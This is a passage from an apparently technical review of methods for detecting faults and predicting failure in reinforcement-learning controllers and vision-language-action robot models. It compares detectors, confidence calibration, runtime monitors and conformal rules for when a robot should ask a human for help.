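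In an early comparison, *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) found that ensembles were best overall at detecting unfamiliar situations, although dropout did better on a pendulum task. When they made the pole in a balancing task four times as long, an ensemble had an average AUROC of 0.88. On the pendulum task, ensembles averaged at most about 0.60, while dropout reached 0.68 on one altered version.

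Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They used six simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a lunar lander, with ten trained policies for each, and introduced four kinds of fault: noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and stuck actuators. None of the detectors used policy entropy, so the results don't show where it would rank. The table shows averages for six of the detectors. The false alarm rate is for a threshold that flags 95% of the time steps after a fault.

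| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate | Steps until first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar states | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27 |
| Time-series statistics (DEXTER) | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46 |
| Error of one dynamics model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 12 |
| Error of a dynamics ensemble (PEDM) | 0.917 | 22.0% | 13 |
| Mittag and colleagues' method (ACTI) | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11 |

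Ensemble disagreement measures only how much the models' predictions differ from one another. The dynamics detectors also use what actually happened, so they can reveal a fault even when every model made the same wrong prediction.

ACTI compares how well one network predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous one. A version with only the forward prediction had about the same AUROC and raised the alarm two steps sooner, so the comparison was unnecessary. The gains came from simpler techniques, such as measuring each score against its normal value at that point in the episode and averaging over 20 steps.

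Including the action in the prediction also helped, raising the AUROC by 0.01 and triggering the first alarm six steps earlier. The tested policies were nearly deterministic, and Mittag and colleagues think the benefit could be larger for more random policies. If a car steers at random, its next position is hard to predict from its current position alone. But the software records the steering angle it drew, so a detector that uses this record can avoid mistaking the controller's randomness for a fault.

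Even good detectors produce many false alarms at the thresholds in common use. For the delays in the table, most thresholds were set so that about 5% of normal steps would trigger an alarm. At that rate, a fault-free machine would spend about three minutes of every hour in alarm.

### Faults that detectors miss

The faults in that comparison were relatively easy to detect. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a wider range of faults, using a single lunar lander controller. For six of the nine faults, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC and its average delay. Each episode continued for 334 steps after the fault began, so a delay of 334 means the alarm never went off.

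| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensor readings | Time-series statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Stuck actuator | Density of familiar states | 0.919 | 45 |
| Every movement too large | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements gradually becoming too large | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Delayed sensor readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| One action weaker than normal | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

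Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one looks normal by itself. A fault that affects only one action can't be detected until the controller takes that action. PEDM's long delays instead came from its threshold, which was the highest score in fault-free flight. Few later scores exceeded it, even when they were clearly higher than normal, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a timely alarm.

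In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) studied errors that persist from one step to the next, such as those from a smudge on a camera lens. They kept the amount of sensor noise constant but made successive errors correlated. PEDM, which checks one step at a time, had an average AUROC of 0.59. Their detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics over the last ten steps and had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.99.

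The ranking reversed for severe changes to the machine or the forces on it. PEDM scored at least 0.90 in nine of ten such tests, while DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.73. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. DEXTER is slow, but *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces its 794 statistics for each sensor reading with two. The paper reports about 600 times less computation, and accuracy about five percentage points higher than strong earlier methods.

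Some published results overstate how well detectors work, because a detector's score can rise during an episode even if nothing goes wrong. A test that compares steps after a fault with steps before it counts this drift as detection of the fault. One detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* had an AUROC of 0.90 by that method but only 0.54 when Mittag and colleagues compared each step with the same step of a fault-free flight.

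### New cities, new manoeuvres and hidden vehicles

Detection results in driving are weaker when the changes come from real roads. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) used Shifts, a set of recordings for training networks to predict how vehicles will move. The test recordings include cities and weather absent from training. Four baseline scores from imitation-based models had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.53, hardly better than guessing. An ensemble of five networks did no better than a single network.

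De Vita and colleagues proposed a different score. A network predicts the second half of a vehicle's recent path from the first half, and the score measures how much the network's internal representation would have to change to fit the real path. This raised the AUROC to 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the prediction error.

They also removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data of another dataset, Argoverse, and tested whether the score could detect the missing manoeuvres. The AUROCs were 0.70, 0.71 and 0.79. However, the unfamiliar manoeuvres often had lower scores than the familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern in Shifts. An alarm set to go off at high scores would have missed many of them, and a designer can't check in advance whether unfamiliar manoeuvres will score higher or lower without examples of them.

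The score did much better at warning of crashes in a simple motorway simulator, where a PPO controller drove the car. One second before impact, its AUROC was 0.96 at intersections and roundabouts and above 0.99 during merges. Half of the test episodes ended in a crash, so these figures don't show how many false alarms a driver would get for each correct one.

More realistic simulators have a different limitation. *Fail2Drive* (2026) points out that many CARLA benchmarks reuse the objects, road users and scenarios from training, which makes it hard to test a controller in unfamiliar situations.

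Ensembles can miss hidden road users, even in familiar surroundings. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) uses an ensemble that predicts what a car's sensors will detect next, and warns that its members may agree when the danger is a vehicle the sensors can't detect. If a parked van hides a cyclist, every member may predict an empty road for the next tenth of a second, and may be right until the cyclist appears.

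## Whether a robot's confidence in its next action predicts success

A robot can fail in a familiar kitchen and succeed in a new one, so its operator needs a prediction of success as well as a novelty alarm. Many vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, compute a probability for every possible command. The probability of the chosen command can be read as confidence with almost no extra computation, but it is a limited guide to success because it describes only the next motion, and success depends on everything the robot does until the task ends. Policy entropy was also an unreliable warning in smaller reinforcement-learning controllers.

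### From seven probabilities to one figure

OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters, issues seven commands at each step. Three move the robot's hand, three rotate it, and one opens or closes the gripper. The model divides the range of each command into 256 bins and treats each bin as a token, much as a language model treats a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every bin, and the robot executes the most probable one. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the probabilities of the seven chosen bins:

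c = (1/7) Σ_d max_k p_d(k),

where p_d(k) is the probability of bin k for command d.

The average can be high even when one command is very uncertain. If six commands each have a probability of 98% and the gripper command has 51%, the average is still 91%. The average also depends on the width of the bins. If two neighbouring bins each have a probability of 50%, the confidence for that command is only 50%, even though the two options differ by just 0.4% of the range.

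### Calibration is different from ranking

A robot's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the robot succeeds, so that the robot succeeds in 80% of the trials for which it reports 80% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It groups trials with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages these gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)² over all trials, where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower values are better on both measures.

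Suppose a robot makes ten attempts. It reports 90% confidence in five of them and succeeds in four, then reports 60% in the other five and succeeds in two. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is their average weighted by group size, is 0.15. The squared differences between confidence and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, add up to 2.25, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.225.

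Unlike the previous two figures, AUROC directly measures whether the robot was less confident in the attempts that failed. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt had lower confidence than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. The table compares the robot's confidence with two other ways of reporting confidence for the same ten attempts.

| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
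|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in five attempts, 60% in five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% in every attempt | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 99% in every success, 98% in every failure | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1 |

A robot that always reports its overall success rate as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but gives no warning of any particular failure. In the last row, every failure has lower confidence than every success, but someone who took the 98% literally would never intervene.

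The Brier score reflects both properties. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) splits it into a calibration error and a term that shrinks as the confidence separates successes from failures. For the first row, the calibration error is 0.025 and the other term is 0.2.

Designers often correct poor calibration with Platt scaling, which replaces c with 1/(1 + exp(−(αc + β))) and fits α and β to attempts with known outcomes. If α is positive, the attempts stay in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC doesn't change. Platt scaling can therefore fix the problem in the last row of the table but not the one in the middle row.

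### Confidence before the robot moves

Zollo and Zemel tested four models (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. They ran each model on four suites of ten tasks, and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three of those suites, with 500 trials for each of the 22 combinations of model and suite. They recorded confidence before the first movement, when stopping is safest.

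The table shows six of the combinations. The last column is the Brier score for always guessing the true success rate, calculated from the published success rates.

| Model and suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
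| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| UniVLA, Object | 96.2% | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.037 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |

In all four model families, the Brier score was higher on tasks the robot failed more often. This is partly automatic, because even the constant guess scores worse as the success rate falls towards 50%. ECE rose clearly with task error only for OpenVLA and MolmoAct. UniVLA succeeded in 97% of the Spatial trials but still had an ECE of 0.162, mostly because its confidence was too low. Zollo and Zemel suggest that UniVLA and NORA may differ from the other two because their tokens stand for compressed movements instead of separate commands.

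In all 22 combinations, a constant guess equal to the exact success rate had a better Brier score than the model's confidence. An operator wouldn't know that rate in advance but could estimate it from past trials. The raw confidence may still contain some information about individual trials, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the probability of success.

### Two inexpensive corrections

The wording of an instruction affects a model's confidence even when the meaning stays the same. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 rephrasings of each instruction, such as "lift" for "pick up". They averaged OpenVLA's confidence over these versions while the robot acted on the original. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 40% on both Spatial (from 0.088 to 0.053) and Object, and by 24% on Goal. For the other three models, tested only on Spatial, it fell by 3% to 7% or rose slightly.

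OpenVLA's Brier score fell by only 3% to 4%, so the method mostly brought confidence closer to the average success rate and did little to identify which trials would fail. Rephrasing the instruction also often changed what the robot would have done. On Spatial, only 13% of rephrasings led to exactly the same first motion as the original.

The other correction fits a separate Platt curve to each command and averages the results. Zollo and Zemel used it after finding that calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between commands, possibly because some movements are rare in the training data. They fitted the curves on 20% of the trials and tested them on the rest. This lowered ECE by up to almost 20% compared with a single curve, without changing the robot's movements. Unlike a single curve, it can also change how the trials rank by confidence, because it changes how much each command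 contributes to the average.

### Confident motions after the task is lost

Zollo and Zemel also tracked confidence through each attempt, using OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on three suites. In all six combinations of model and suite, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the attempt, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in confidence between successful and failed attempts also tended to be widest around the middle. The halfway point is based on the attempt's final length, which is unknown until the attempt ends.

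Calibration may improve at first because the robot sees the scene better as it approaches the object. It declines later because the probabilities measure how well a motion matches the training data, rather than whether the task will succeed. For example, if a robot misses a wine bottle and carries its empty gripper to the rack, each next motion still has a high probability because the arm's path looks like those in the training data, even though the chance of success is close to zero. The same can happen after the bottle has fallen over, if the usual next motion is to pull the arm back.

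Low confidence can be just as misleading. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues point out that it makes no difference whether an empty gripper is open or closed while the arm is moving. If human demonstrators opened and closed it at random, a model that imitates them perfectly will have low confidence in a command that has no effect on success.

Averaging confidence over all the steps so far improved the Brier score throughout the attempt but generally made the expected calibration error (ECE) worse. Failed attempts had lower averages than successful ones, but their averages were still far too high. Near the end of the task, even the least confident group of attempts had high confidence, although almost all of them failed.

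Averaging over a whole attempt can also hide a short period of uncertainty. Suppose an attempt lasts 500 steps and the entropy is 1 except for 50 steps around a bad grasp, when it is 3. The average is 1.2, lower than for an attempt with a harmless, steady entropy of 1.3. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, instead average OpenVLA's entropy over windows of a few seconds and use the highest of these averages. Their full method also gives different weights to the seven commands and to moments when a command changes direction. The table shows how well each score ranked failed attempts above successful ones.

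| LIBERO suite | AUROC, average entropy | AUROC, full method |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.845 | 0.936 |
| Object | 0.542 | 0.793 |
| Goal | 0.641 | 0.811 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.468 | 0.838 |

Raw entropy therefore predicted outcomes well on one suite but was close to chance on two others. The improved scores depend on attempts with known outcomes, which Tang and colleagues used to choose the window length and weights. They argue that rapid changes of direction are a sign of failure, but their tuning gave those moments very little weight on Object and Goal.

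The full method can run while the robot is working, but these AUROCs are for complete attempts, so the highest-scoring window may come after the robot has failed. Failed attempts in LIBERO run until a time limit, while successful ones stop early. Failures therefore contain more windows, which by itself tends to raise their maximum score.

### Training the model on its own failures

If imitation doesn't teach a model to be less confident when it is failing, further training might. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, took OpenVLA's successful and failed attempts at the same LIBERO-10 tasks and paired moments at the same fraction of each attempt's length. For each pair, training minimized

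[max(0, 0.2 − c(success) + c(failure))]².

The loss is zero when confidence is at least 20 percentage points higher in the successful attempt than in the failed one. If confidence is 90% in the successful attempt and 85% in the failed one, the loss is 0.0225, and training pushes the two confidences further apart.

Godwin tested the ranking on 100 new starting positions by averaging confidence up to step 130 and up to step 260. The unmodified model had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than chance, but the test had too few failures (42) to distinguish this from guessing. After training, the AUROC was 0.74. The two AUROCs were calculated using different summaries of the seven commands, but using the original summary for both still gives an increase from 0.45 to 0.73.

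The robot's success rate fell from 58% to an average of 55% over three training runs (58, 54 and 53 successes in the 100 trials). This small drop could be chance, but the training could plausibly have caused it. Changing the probabilities can change which command is most probable, and therefore what the robot does. A failed attempt may also contain many correct movements, and training lowers the model's confidence in those too.

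A separate predictor avoids this risk. Godwin trained a linear probe with 4,097 parameters to predict failure from the unmodified model's internal features. The probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and left the robot's behaviour unchanged. CalVLA scored higher, but the 95% interval for its advantage ran from −0.01 to 0.20, so the probe was not clearly worse. On the 50 starting positions used to choose settings, the probe scored higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.63 for CalVLA.

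### Predicting the outcome step by step

A separate predictor can learn directly from outcomes by treating every moment of a failed attempt as an example of failure, but this gives it misleading examples. Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time once it has grasped a cup. If it later drops the cup in one attempt, the moment of the good grasp still counts as a failure.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use temporal-difference learning instead. They train each prediction to match the predictor's own prediction at the next step, and only the last one to match the outcome. The moment before the grasp then gets a target of about 0.8 instead of 0. They prove that the predictor with the lowest expected Brier score is a value function, which reinforcement learning uses to estimate future reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this value is the probability of success given what has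 happened so far.

In simulation, the method improved calibration more reliably than it improved ranking. The table shows results on LIBERO tasks not used in training, for recurrent networks that take the model's internal features as input. π0 is a vision-language-action model that generates continuous movements.

| Robot model | Predictor trained on | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Outcomes directly | 0.172 | 0.65 |
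| π0 | Temporal differences | 0.097 | 0.83 |
| OpenVLA | Outcomes directly | 0.255 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA | Temporal differences | 0.218 | 0.65 |

A predictor that used only OpenVLA's action probabilities did even better on that model, with a Brier score of 0.197 and an AUROC of 0.73. The probabilities therefore contain useful information, but a network has to be trained on outcomes to interpret them over time.

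Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used such a predictor to choose among ten sampled actions at each step. OpenVLA then succeeded in 55% of attempts at three new tasks, a higher rate than when it always took its most probable action. Randomness helps here by supplying alternatives, but the method needs a simulator to determine the result of each action.

### Measuring familiarity when there are no tokens

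Many newer models generate continuous movements by flow matching and have no token probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence from how closely the current situation resembles successful demonstrations. It assigns a random list of +1s and −1s to each moment in the demonstrations and trains a small network to predict that list from the robot model's internal features.

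If a situation occurs only once, the network can memorize the list assigned to it, and the average squared entry of the network's output is 1. If n very similar moments have different lists, the best prediction is the average of those lists, whose squared entries average about 1/n. A large average squared entry therefore suggests an unfamiliar situation. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after a lift. Platt scaling, fitted to attempts with known outcomes, converts the average score so far into a probability of success.

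The table shows simulated results for π0.5, a flow-matching model, during LIBERO tasks.

| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess from past success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Linear predictor trained on outcomes | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant guess has the lowest ECE of the three but, like the middle row of the ten-attempt example, can't identify any failures. VLAConf has the highest ECE but is by far the best at ranking failures.

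VLAConf is also fast. On a version of OpenVLA, it took 65 milliseconds per estimate, about the same as reading the token probabilities, while averaging over rephrased instructions took 713 milliseconds.

Huang, Gu and colleagues then let an expert controller take over briefly in the attempts with the lowest confidence. Helping in 10% of attempts raised success from 88.7% to 94.7%, while helping in a random 9% raised it only to 89.7%. However, they selected the low-confidence attempts using complete recordings, which a robot doesn't have while it is working.

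### Monitors for features and plans

A runtime monitor has to warn of failure early enough for a person or another system to intervene. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) trains a network to predict failure from the robot model's internal features. STAC (2024) checks whether the robot's plans are consistent. The original version samples several plans for the same moment, while STAC-Single, which needs less computation, compares successive plans. This comparison works for robots that plan further ahead than they execute, because their successive plans overlap.

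*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the difference between overlapping plans with the size of the planned movements. Large differences suggest that the robot keeps changing its plan, and large movements often come just before a failure. A small network takes both measurements over time, along with the task instruction, as input. The table shows the AUROC after the first quarter of an attempt, on simulated tasks that the monitors were not trained on.

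| Robot model and benchmark | ActProbe | SAFE | STAC-Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.68 | not applicable |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

In one comparison, successive plans predicted success slightly better than repeated sampling did (0.71 against 0.68, with the same kind of network). But disagreement between plans doesn't always mean the robot will fail, because it may switch between two equally good grasps and still settle on one in time.

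AUROC doesn't show whether an alarm comes before the failure. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count a detection only if it comes no later than the moment when the failure becomes apparent. An AI model identified that moment from video. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, uses internal features, and they train it only on the part of each failed attempt before that moment. Otherwise, they argue, a monitor learns to recognize a bowl that has already dropped instead of one that is about to drop.

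The table shows results on a larger version of LIBERO. Each score is the average share of failures detected in time as the false alarm rate varies from 0% to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20% at best.

| Monitor | New tasks | New skills |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 40% | 39% |
| SAFE | 40% | 30% |
| STAC | 28% | 22% |
| ActProbe | 23% | 14% |

ActProbe does much worse here than in its own paper. The two papers use different robot models, tasks and measures, and each includes its own reruns of competing methods, so neither comparison shows conclusively which monitor is best. At these false alarm rates, even the best monitor missed most failures or caught them too late.

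Podolinsky and colleagues also tried to choose thresholds that limit both false alarms and missed failures. Their procedure set no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 training runs, depending on the target, because the monitor wasn't good enough. In the remaining runs, the false alarm limit held on new tasks 40% to 86% of the time, compared with at most 21% for two standard procedures that limit only false alarms.

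*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast of a proposed action's outcome. This forecast could reveal a problem not yet visible in the scene, such as an arm about to knock over a glass.

### Tests on physical robots

The results so far come from simulation, and the evidence from physical robots is weaker. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used recordings of two robot arms, a WidowX running OpenVLA and a Franka running a token-based version of π0. Five simple summaries of the raw action probabilities all had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.53. The table compares one of these summaries with learned predictors on tasks the predictors were not trained on.

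| Predictor | WidowX AUROC | WidowX Brier | Franka AUROC | Franka Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.48 | 0.282 | 0.48 | 0.294 |
| Action probabilities, temporal differences | 0.73 | 0.192 | 0.57 | 0.228 |
| Internal features, outcomes directly | 0.70 | 0.213 | 0.57 | 0.288 |
| Internal features, temporal differences | 0.71 | 0.153 | 0.68 | 0.215 |

Half of the Franka attempts failed, so always guessing 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. The best predictor did only slightly better than that, and one of the learned predictors did worse. A version of SAFE had the highest AUROC on the WidowX, 0.83, but its score isn't a probability. These AUROCs use the full recordings, so they include alarms that came too late. A predictor trained on simulated LIBERO tasks did little better than chance on the WidowX, with an AUROC of 0.54.

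Huang, Gu and colleagues tested VLAConf in 151 attempts with a physical Franka arm. The last column again shows a constant guess equal to the true success rate, calculated from the number of successes.

| Task | Successes | ECE | Brier score | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
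| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

They conclude that the confidence remains informative on a real robot, but it scored worse than the constant guess on all three tasks. They don't report an AUROC for these attempts, so it is unclear whether the confidence ranked failures better than chance.

ActProbe, trained only in simulation, correctly classified 11 of 24 attempts by a humanoid to pick up an object. SAFE classified 5 correctly and STAC-Single 1. All three did worse than the better of two fixed rules, always raising the alarm or never raising it, which would have been right at least 12 times. On a physical robot with a new task, VLA-TuG scored 26% on its measure of timely detection and SAFE scored 25%, not far above the 20% for random alarms.

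The most encouraging result on physical robots comes from *LM-X* (2026), which triggers an alarm when uncertainty about the robot's actions rises suddenly, rather than whenever it is high. Across seven physical tasks, with false alarms in 10% of successful attempts, the alarm came an average of 1.54 seconds before the failure. Without the model's large-scale pretraining, the average was 0.93 seconds. Either may be enough time to stop an arm automatically, but both leave a person very little time to understand the problem and take over.

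## Rules for deciding when to ask a human

A rule for when a machine should defer to a human has to compare what happens if the machine acts with what happens if the human decides. A warning that the machine's action may fail isn't enough to justify deferring, because the human may do no better and asking takes time.

### Comparing the costs

A controller should defer when

expected harm if it acts > expected harm if the human decides + cost of asking and waiting.

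*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) calls the same comparison the "intervention advantage", the expected gain from intervening now instead of letting the machine continue.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two actions in each of four situations. Each request to a remote operator counts as 2 units of harm. A failure counts as 100 units, except for putting a parcel on the wrong shelf, which counts as 5.

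| Situation | Action probabilities | Policy entropy | Failure rate, robot / human | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good ways round a bin | 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.1 | 2.1 | Act |
| Crossing a road in thick fog | 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 30% / 29% | 30 | 31 | Act |
| Choosing a shelf for a parcel | 70% / 30% | 0.61 | 30% / 1% | 1.5 | 2.05 | Act |
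| A police officer's hand signal | 95% / 5% | 0.20 | 5% / 1% | 5 | 3 | Ask |

An alarm that goes off above an entropy of 0.5 would call the operator in the three situations where the robot should act, and stay silent in the one where it should ask. In the fog, the operator sees the same grey camera image as the robot and can hardly do better. (If the robot can simply wait for the fog to lift, the comparison should include that option too, and it probably wins.)

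A threshold on the robot's failure rate is enough in the special case where the human never errs and every failure does the same harm H. The robot should then ask whenever its failure rate exceeds the loss from asking divided by H, which is 2% for the first two situations. Statisticians call this Chow's rule. Lin and colleagues point out that it fails for machines that take many steps, because two situations with the same risk of failure can differ in how easily the machine can recover. Their example is a software agent that may open the wrong file or send an email to the wrong person.

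The cost rule requires the failure rates of both the robot and the human, and designers usually know neither. Raw confidence scores are poor estimates of the robot's rate, and designers have to measure the human's rate separately.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns an unreliable confidence score into a rule with a guaranteed error rate. It needs a set of calibration cases, which are situations where someone has recorded the correct action. With 99 cases and an error target of 10%, it works like this:

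1. For each case, the designer looks up the confidence that the model gave to the correct action and subtracts it from 1. If the model gave the correct action 70%, the score is 0.3.
2. The designer sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action whose score is at most 0.85, which means a confidence of at least 15%.
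4. If one action survives, the robot carries it out. If two or more survive, it asks.

If the robot's confidences in four possible actions are 62%, 25%, 8% and 5%, two actions remain as options and it asks a human. If they are 88%, 6%, 4% and 2%, only one remains and the robot acts.

The guarantee assumes that the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. The score of its correct action is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the rule keeps the correct action. For N old situations and an error target ε, the threshold is the score in place (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The guarantee does not require the model's confidences to be accurate. Inaccurate confidences only make the system keep more actions and ask a human more often.

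The 10% error rate is an average over all situations. If one situation in ten involves snow, a robot that is always wrong in snow and always right elsewhere meets the target. The rate is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 cases, about one set in 100 is so unrepresentative that the correct action is kept as an option less than about 82% of the time.

Strict targets also need a lot of data. With 99 cases, the lowest error target the method can meet without keeping every action is 1%. A target of one error in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 cases.

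### Robots that ask about their plans

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to robots that plan in words. In its system, KnowNo, a language model is given a description of the scene and an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it assigns to each option's letter serves as its confidence in that option. If a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter, both options may pass the threshold, in which case the robot asks which bowl the person meant.

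The robot completes the task at the promised rate if the human always picks the correct option when it is shown. When it isn't shown, the human stops the robot, so some of the permitted failures are harmless stops. The dangerous failures happen when only one option remains and it is wrong, because the robot then acts without asking anyone.

Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and a stricter internal target because the calibration set might be unrepresentative. By their formula, being 99% sure that the error rate is below 15% requires calibrating for an error rate of about 11%.

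Tasks with several steps need a different calibration, because errors accumulate and each action changes what the robot sees next. Multiplying the confidences of the steps doesn't solve this. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so the product is 25%, but the chance that both succeed is 50% if they need the same side and zero if they need opposite sides.

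KnowNo instead gives each calibration task a single score, the model's lowest confidence in the correct action at any step. If its confidence was 70%, 90%, 20% and 80% over four steps, the task's score is 20%. The robot applies the threshold calculated from these scores at every step. All the correct actions in a task pass the threshold exactly when the one with the lowest confidence does, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

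The table shows the results on two physical robots. The target was 75% for sorting toy food over several steps and 85% for single tasks in an office kitchen. The simpler method keeps adding options until their raw confidences reach a fixed total. Ren and colleagues chose that total so that both methods planned equally well.

| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
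| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Across their experiments, Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduced human help by 10–24 percentage points compared with the baselines (a fall from 72% of steps to 58% is 14 points). KnowNo still needed a lot of help, asking at least once in 92% of trials in the sorting task.

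In the kitchen tests, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, as guaranteed, but completed only 76% of the tasks because the robot could not always carry out its plans. The guarantee assumes that it can, that the text describes the scene correctly, and that new situations resemble the calibration cases.

The assumption that the human answers correctly matters more when the robot asks more often. If the person in the kitchen picked the wrong option 5% of the time, a robot that asks in 67% of tasks would fail in about another 3% of tasks, and calibrating the robot would not reveal these failures.

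When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured the last two letters regardless of which options they stood for, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87% but the help rate rose to 86%. The guarantee still held with the worse model because humans helped more often.

### Limiting how often the robot asks

A robot that always asks for help is as safe as the human it asks, but it isn't useful. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits both how often the robot's set of candidate actions omits the correct one and how often the robot asks. Its method, RCIP, predicts what a person intends, works out the best action for each likely intention, and asks only if those actions differ. For example, if "vegetables" and "produce" go in the same bin, the robot doesn't need to ask which of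 the two the person is sorting.

RCIP tunes the confidence threshold together with a setting that sharpens or flattens the confidences. It tries thousands of combinations on 400 calibration cases and keeps those where the data make it very unlikely that either rate exceeds its limit. If no combination passes, the designer learns before deployment that the two limits can't be certified together.

The limits conflict because a question can prevent failure only in the task where the robot asks it. If a robot succeeds in 59% of tasks alone and must succeed in 85%, it has to ask in at least 26% of tasks, even if it asks only when it would otherwise fail.

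Those numbers come from one of Lidard and colleagues' simulations, in which a robot car and a human-driven car have to pass through a set of narrow hallways without meeting. The table also includes a physical two-armed robot that sorts household objects, with a target of 75%. Under the entropy rule, the robot asks a human whenever the entropy of the predicted actions exceeds a fixed threshold.

| Method | Hallways: success | Hallways: asked | Sorting: success | Sorting: asked |
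|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCIP | 86% | 27% | 75% | 85% |
| KnowNo | 87% | 58% | 75% | 93% |
| Entropy rule | 61% | 3% | 94% | 88% |
| Never asks | 59% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

In the hallways, RCIP asked for help about as rarely as is mathematically possible. The entropy rule hardly ever asked and did little better than a robot that never asks. On the sorting task, however, the entropy rule succeeded more often than KnowNo and asked less. Its weakness is that nobody knows in advance which of these results a given threshold will produce.

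Lidard and colleagues report that, in a simulated house, RCIP succeeded 86% of the time without asking, while the robot that never asks succeeded 61% of the time. This difference is hard to explain. Questions can't account for it, and although sharpening the confidences can change which action ranks first, a gain of 25 points from that alone would be surprising.

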